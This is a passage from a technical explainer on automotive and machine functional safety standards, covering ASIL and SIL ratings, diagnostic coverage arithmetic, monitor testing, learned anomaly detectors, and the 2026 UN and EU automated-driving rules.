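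Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what the system could do wrong and when that would hurt somebody. They then give each safety requirement an integrity level, which determines how strict the development process and the hardware targets must be.

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are probably fatal. Exposure runs from E1, for very rare driving conditions, to E4, for common ones. Controllability runs from C1, where almost anyone could prevent the harm, to C3, where hardly anyone could. A table in the standard combines these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

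Suppose a fault in a car's motor drive makes the car accelerate by itself in town. The fault could kill a pedestrian (S3), and the car spends much of its time in town (E4). If nearly every driver would brake in time (C1), the ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody can brake (C3), so the same fault is rated ASIL D. The car's own emergency braking counts as a safety mechanism, not as controllability, and the manufacturer has to prove that it works.

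IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), based on how much the safety function must reduce the risk. For functions in continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. The range is 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours for SIL 2, and 10 to 100 for SIL 3.

### Random failures and systematic faults

The timing of a random hardware failure is unpredictable, but across many identical parts such failures occur at a fairly steady rate. A supplier with records from a million transistors can therefore estimate how many fail per billion hours, and reliability handbooks such as Siemens' SN 29500 give rates that engineers adjust for temperature and load.

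A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design, software or manufacturing process. Suppose a timer in the delivery robot's motor software overflows after 49 days without a restart, and the robot fails. Every robot in the fleet has this fault. A failure rate per hour means little for this fault, because it depends entirely on how often operators restart their robots.

The standards therefore set numerical targets for random failures, but prescribe reviews, coding rules, tests and independent assessments for systematic faults, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A monitor can also catch systematic faults, for example when a timeout reveals that software has frozen, but the manufacturer cannot claim a percentage for this detection in the hardware calculation.

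The worn winding does not fit neatly into either group. Heat ages the insulation, so the failure rate rises over time, but the calculations usually assume a constant rate. They are valid only if technicians replace the motor before it wears out.

### Working out diagnostic coverage

ISO 26262 uses the term "safety mechanism" for the technical means of detecting a fault or controlling its effects so that the vehicle stays safe. An alarm that triggers no response does not qualify. The measure of how much a mechanism detects is diagnostic coverage:

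diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ total dangerous failure rate

A motor drive has a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 per billion hours. With 90% coverage, 100 remain undetected, and with 99% coverage, 10 remain. ISO 26262 has these default targets for its upper levels:

| Level | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Minimum single-point fault metric | Minimum latent-fault metric |
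|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B (recommended) | Below 100 | 90% | 60% |
| ASIL C | Below 100 | 97% | 80% |
| ASIL D | Below 10 | 99% | 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate due to failures that cannot cause harm by themselves, because they are either harmless or covered by a mechanism. If all the drive's failures are dangerous, the metric equals the mechanism's coverage.

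With 90% coverage, the drive does not satisfy ASIL C. Its failure rate is exactly 100, when it must be below 100, and its coverage is well short of the required 97%. With 99% coverage, the drive comfortably meets ASIL C and reaches the coverage that ASIL D requires, but it does not satisfy ASIL D because its failure rate is exactly 10 and must be below 10.

The drive shares this limit with everything else that could violate the same safety goal, including the sensors, the computer and the power supply. If the drive may account for only 3 of the 10 allowed failures, it needs 99.7% coverage. This is hard to justify, because the highest coverage that ISO 26262 lists for typical mechanisms is 99%. Choosing more reliable parts or adding a second channel is often more practical than improving the monitor.

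IEC 61508 instead assigns a rate exactly on a boundary to the lower level, so exactly 100 undetected failures per billion hours is SIL 2 and exactly 10 is SIL 3. The standard also limits the level by the share of failures that are safe or detected. A single complex channel needs a share of at least 90% for SIL 2 and 99% for SIL 3, so both tests give the same result for this drive.

Coverage is weighted by failure rate, so a weak check lowers overall coverage more on an unreliable part than on a reliable one. The table uses illustrative figures to divide the drive's failures among four parts.

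| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Coverage | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transistors | 400 | 99% | 4 |
| Circuits that switch them | 300 | 99% | 3 |
| Current sensors | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Control processor | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Whole drive | 1,000 | 93.3% | 67 |

The processor causes a tenth of the failures but more than half of the undetected ones. Even perfect monitoring of the other three parts would leave 40 undetected failures per billion hours, four times the ASIL D limit.

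Alarms that come after the fault-tolerant time interval do not count toward diagnostic coverage. If a tenth of a monitor's alarms are late, 99% coverage falls to 89.1%. Out of 1,000 failures per billion hours, 109 are then not detected in time, instead of 10.

### Why the monitor needs testing too

If the monitor's comparison circuit burns out, the vehicle drives as before. The fault matters only if the motor drive also fails, because the monitor then raises no alarm. ISO 26262 calls this kind of hidden fault a latent fault.

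Suppose the monitor fails silently at a rate of 500 per billion hours and is never tested during the vehicle's 10,000-hour life. By the end, 0.5% of monitors have failed, and the average over the vehicle's life is 0.25%. The monitor was meant to detect 990 drive failures per billion hours, so about 2.5 of these go undetected, in addition to the 10 that it could never detect.

Testing the monitor at the start of every ten-hour day reduces the 2.5 failures per billion hours to almost zero. But if the test finds only 90% of the monitor's faults, the other 10% stay hidden for the vehicle's whole life, and the monitor misses about 0.25 failures per billion hours.

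The missing test shows up even more clearly in the latent-fault metric. The drive and monitor together have 1,500 failures per billion hours, and the metric is calculated from the 1,490 that remain after excluding the 10 that the monitor can't detect. If nobody tests the monitor, 500 of these are latent and the metric is 66%, far below the 90% that ASIL D requires. With the test that detects 90% of the monitor's failures, 50 are latent and the metric is 97%.

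The test has to cover the whole path from measurement to response. The delivery robot's morning test feeds the monitor a false residual and checks that the brakes engage. This would reveal a stuck brake relay, which a test of the processor alone would miss. But the false residual bypasses the current sensor, so the sensor needs its own check. If any of these tests fails, the robot must not set off.

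### A simple checker for a complex function

Building a whole driving planner to ASIL D would be extremely difficult. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, a method called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement may become two ASIL B requirements, or one at C and one at A. Engineers may also assign the full ASIL D requirement to a simple checker and develop the complex function under ordinary quality management.

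The car industry has long used a similar arrangement for engine control, called the "E-Gas" concept. The main software calculates the engine's torque from the accelerator pedal and many other inputs. A simpler program calculates the highest torque allowable for the pedal position and intervenes if the actual torque exceeds it. A separate chip sends the main processor test questions and disables the engine's power output if the answers are wrong or late.

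Decomposition relaxes only the requirements on the development process, so the hardware targets for random failures stay at the original level. The checker must be able to fulfil the safety requirement by itself, and it needs the same independence as a Simplex backup: a fault in the complex function must not disturb the checker, and a single cause must not disable both. Engineers have to look for shared mistakes as well as shared hardware, such as a wrong braking figure that both teams copied from the same specification.

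Two channels can exceed the ASIL D limit even if only a small share of their failures have a common cause. If each channel has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and 2% of these have a cause that affects both, these shared causes alone produce 20 failures per billion hours. This percentage is called the beta factor, and IEC 61508 has a method for estimating it.

The checker's inputs also need to be as trustworthy as its logic. On the delivery robot, a checker could enforce a 0.5 m/s limit everywhere using only a wheel-speed sensor. To enforce that limit only near blind exits, it also needs the robot's position and a correct map, so the safety claim also depends on the positioning software. If stopping in place is dangerous, as on a motorway, the function that takes the car to the hard shoulder also needs a high integrity level.

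### Where diagnostic coverage stops

A detection rate for unfamiliar scenes is not diagnostic coverage, because engineers cannot list such scenes or put a rate on each, as they can with the ways a transistor fails.

The overall detection rate depends on how common each case is, as it does with cracked joints and worn bearings. If the delivery robot's detector flags 98% of foggy images but only 40% of images that show cables on the ground, moving the robot from a foggy suburb to a street market with cables on the ground lowers the overall rate, even though the detector is unchanged.

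Even if engineers knew the correct detection rate for one place, they would also need to know how many dangerous misreadings occur per billion hours to calculate how many remain. The number per billion hours depends on the streets, the season and the pedestrians. Misreadings are also more like systematic faults than random transistor failures. A network with fixed settings gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image, so a robot that misreads a particular poster may do so every morning.

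An autoencoder that detects 80% of damaged propeller blades in a test does not automatically have 80% diagnostic coverage. To claim a coverage figure, its maker would have to list the types of damage, find the rate of each from repair records, and measure how many the detector catches in time. This is laborious but possible for hardware faults.

### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require instead

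Suppose a car's camera software correctly detects and tracks a pedestrian, but the prediction software fails to predict that she will cross, so a safety driver has to take over. Every part worked as built, so this is not a fault under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, links ISO 21448 directly to out-of-distribution inputs and rare situations in perception and planning.

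For the delivery robot, the insufficiency might be that its camera software needs contrast to find a kerb, and the triggering condition might be a low sun straight ahead. Engineers first assess whether driving off the kerb could cause unacceptable harm. If so, they change the design, perhaps by adding a laser scanner, or restrict the robot's use, perhaps by keeping it off west-facing streets at sunset. They then test the robot in the known hazardous scenarios.

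ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. Manufacturers aim to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to show that few unknown hazardous ones remain. They must search for scenarios that nobody has thought of, using methods such as long test drives and randomly generated simulations. They set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of collision, and derive from it a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without such a collision. After release, they must watch for new triggering conditions.

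A detector of unfamiliar scenes can contribute to this argument as one of several design measures. The engineers need to show how often the whole robot, with the detector fitted, behaves dangerously in the relevant scenarios. They can do this without claiming a coverage figure for the detector.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the learned component and supplements the two vehicle standards. Engineers derive safety requirements for the component, specify what its training and test data must contain, look for gaps in the data, analyse why the model makes errors, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. ISO 26262 still covers random failures of the processor that runs the model.

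ISO/PAS 8800 also covers changes after release, such as retraining. After one such retraining, the Clausthal car's anomaly monitor no longer flagged a person lying on the ground. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard, and ISO must eventually revise, convert or withdraw it.

### The dispute over learned detectors

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case may rest on a detector that learned from data.

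Some people think a safety case may rely on a learned anomaly detector, but only with good data and strict limits on use. The University of York's AMLAS method takes this approach to machine-learning components in general. Engineers derive measurable requirements from the system's hazards, justify their choice of data, and verify the model on data that its developers did not use. For a delivery robot, a claim might be that, in dry daylight on mapped pavements, the detector flags at least 90% of the images in which the perception model misses an obstacle within two metres.

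A claim that the detector catches 90% of the perception model's misses can be tested. About 30 independent, representative misses, all caught by the detector, would support it. If the perception model misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the detector would reduce the rate of uncaught misses to once in 100,000 hours. To reach the ASIL D limit for hardware, which is once in 100 million hours, the detector could overlook only one miss in 10,000. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 such misses, all caught.

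The opposing position is that a learned detector may only support a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. In Sha's Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269, the safety argument similarly depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. On the delivery robot, the safety claim would depend on the ultrasonic sensor and the brakes. The learned detector could make the robot slow down earlier but never let it go faster, so the claim would still hold if the detector missed every anomaly.

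This arrangement is safer where a conventional sensor can detect the danger. But an ultrasonic sensor cannot recognise a closed lane, a police officer's signal or a flooded underpass. Verifying the stop function does not help if only a learned detector can trigger it, because the safety claim then depends on the detector. Anyone who rejects all evidence from learned detectors must keep the machine away from places where these situations can arise, which requires a reliable way to identify those places.

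Published results support modest claims. The combined runway monitors of Dario and colleagues caught about half of the errors, which might justify a claim to have halved a risk under stated conditions, but nothing close to the reduction that a 99% hardware monitor provides. A manufacturer that needs a larger reduction has to achieve it through independent sensors, lower speeds or a narrower operational design domain.

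Some official documents are compatible with both positions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI components into three groups: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures exist. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation allows safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but their makers can't certify them without a third-party assessment.

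### Machines and industrial robots

ISO 13849 rates the safety functions of machines by Performance Level (PL), from a to e. The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the danger. A heavy delivery robot could seriously injure a frail pedestrian, and it meets people constantly, but it moves at walking pace, so most of them can step aside. This combination requires PL d, which allows 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours.

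The standard also limits the level according to the structure of the control system. A single channel without automatic tests can reach at most PL b, or PL c if it uses only well-tried components, which do not include microprocessors. Automatic tests raise the maximum to PL d, and PL e requires two channels.

Under this rule, the motor drive with 99% coverage cannot be rated above PL d because it has only a single channel, even though its 10 undetected failures per billion hours would fall within the range for PL e. Monitoring earns less credit under ISO 13849 than under ISO 26262 because ISO 13849 is based on the assumption that a coverage estimate may be wrong and that a second channel provides some protection if it is.

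In a single tested channel, the tests must normally run at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function, or else detect a fault and make the machine safe before anyone can be hurt. A delivery robot may need its brakes every minute, so a test every morning is far too infrequent for the braking function itself, which needs continuous monitoring such as the motor-equation check.

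ISO 13849 lists common checks with typical coverage figures, such as 90% to 99% for some plausibility checks. It does not list learned anomaly detectors, so the maker of one would have to justify a figure from failure data.

ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tools, the layout and the people nearby. The 2011 edition set a default of PL d with two channels for safety functions. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual functions, such as stopping or limiting speed, more explicitly. It also divides robots into two classes, with lower requirements for small, slow and weak ones. It incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share their workspace with people and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

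In a factory, a learned detector could detect unusual current in a robot arm's joint and alert a technician, while conventionally verified speed and force limits protect the people nearby. ISO 10218 covers industrial settings, so it does not apply to the delivery robot on public pavements. The delivery robot's maker could use ISO 13849 for the brakes and UL 4600 to structure the overall safety case.

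### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's two sets of rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, differ in legal effect. The forum voted for both in June 2026. No. 185 provides for approvals that other participating countries recognise, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

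The global regulation covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should begin a process to adopt all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must explain in writing if it cannot.

Neither sets a diagnostic coverage figure for the driving system as a whole. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, the safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must support the case with simulation, controlled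 testing and real-world data.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that nobody can yet objectively measure this standard in the draft regulation. It also criticised the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions" as absolute, saying it ignores obscured sensors and the physics of braking. The Alliance still supported adopting the regulation. Its first objection matters for monitors because, without a measurable limit, an authority has to judge whether a given detection rate is good enough.

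The final amendments to the global regulation cover how a manufacturer describes the system's response to failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions as possible responses, and the manufacturer has to explain which one applies. These resemble the delivery robot's ladder of responses.

The rules also mention "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that these words have no distinct meanings and cover any failure in the system's ability to drive. The phrase also covers warnings from other vehicle systems, faults within the automated driving system, and faults that give no warning signal but that a human driver would perceive. The manufacturer therefore needs monitors for what a driver would normally feel through the steering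 wheel or the seat, such as a vibrating wheel.

The guidance is vaguer about where a failing car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under another proposal, the car should stop completely with its parking brake on, though how it does so may vary with the situation and its remaining capabilities. The UN requirements specify when a car must reach this state, but not the manoeuvre or the final position. On this reading, a manufacturer whose cars stopped in live lanes, as in Wuhan, would have to justify that choice in its safety case.

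### Comparison with the EU regulation

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), separate functional safety from operational safety. Functional safety concerns malfunctions, while operational safety concerns functional insufficiencies, disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable misuse. This distinction matches the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

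It requires the ADS to "self-diagnose faults and failures" and to assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If it can't, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, taking account of any loss of braking or steering. The vehicle should stop "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". The planned deceleration should not exceed 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, so a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 28 metres to stop.

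The EU text is more specific than the UN guidance about the place, but neither gives a minimum detection rate. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria using, where available, accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. The overall risk must not be higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services.

One EU provision lets a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. This leaves a gap for intermittent faults. For example, a cracked joint that opens only when hot could pass the self-check once the motor had cooled, and the vehicle could legally set off with the fault still there.

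*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026, mainly to cover automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The EU had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year, and the amendment is a step towards lifting this limit for parking systems. It also aligns several definitions with the UN framework but leaves the general requirements on failures unchanged.

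Under the amendment, a car with a parking system may continue immediately if it only appears to have left its operational design domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside. This avoids needless stops after false alarms, but the manufacturer still has to show that the confirmation is reliable, because a positioning error can also hide a real departure.

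### Reporting failures in service

Both sets of rules still apply after approval. The UN rules require audited safety management systems that cover the automated system's whole life, UN News (2026) reports. Manufacturers must also report safety-related incidents and system failures, according to Gardner.

The wording of reporting criteria determines which monitor alarms an authority sees. An August proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would replace "failure in an actuator used by the ADS" with a hardware failure that compromises the ability to perform the entire driving task. It would also change the wording on lost redundancy and keep reduced computing capability on the list. Under the narrower wording, a motor that draws extra current but still delivers full power would probably not need a report. This keeps trivial faults out of the reporting system,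 but authorities may not see early signs of failure, and the manufacturer has to look for them in its own fleet data.

Carmakers worry about having to file too many reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that needing a tow truck may be a poor sign of severity because a minor knock to a sensor can immobilise an automated car. It wanted the thresholds to match existing US reporting rules. These are reasonable objections to counting minor injuries as serious ones, but an immobilised car is still useful evidence for judging monitors, even if nobody was hurt, because it shows how the vehicle responded to the damage.

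The EU rules require the vehicle to record failures, minimal risk manoeuvres, the minimal risk conditions it reaches and any requests to a remote operator, each with the time, position and software version. These records could help investigators establish the cause of an outage like the one in Wuhan. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for automated driving, separates field monitoring from cybersecurity monitoring. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) combines the two and feeds incident analysis back into the safety case.

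GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group plans to keep amending its rules, and that final proposals for the next phase are due by January 2029. The UN rules apply to cars, buses, lorries and certain light four-wheeled vehicles, and the EU rules apply to cars, buses and lorries. Pavement robots may eventually come under the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN expert groups have concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category.
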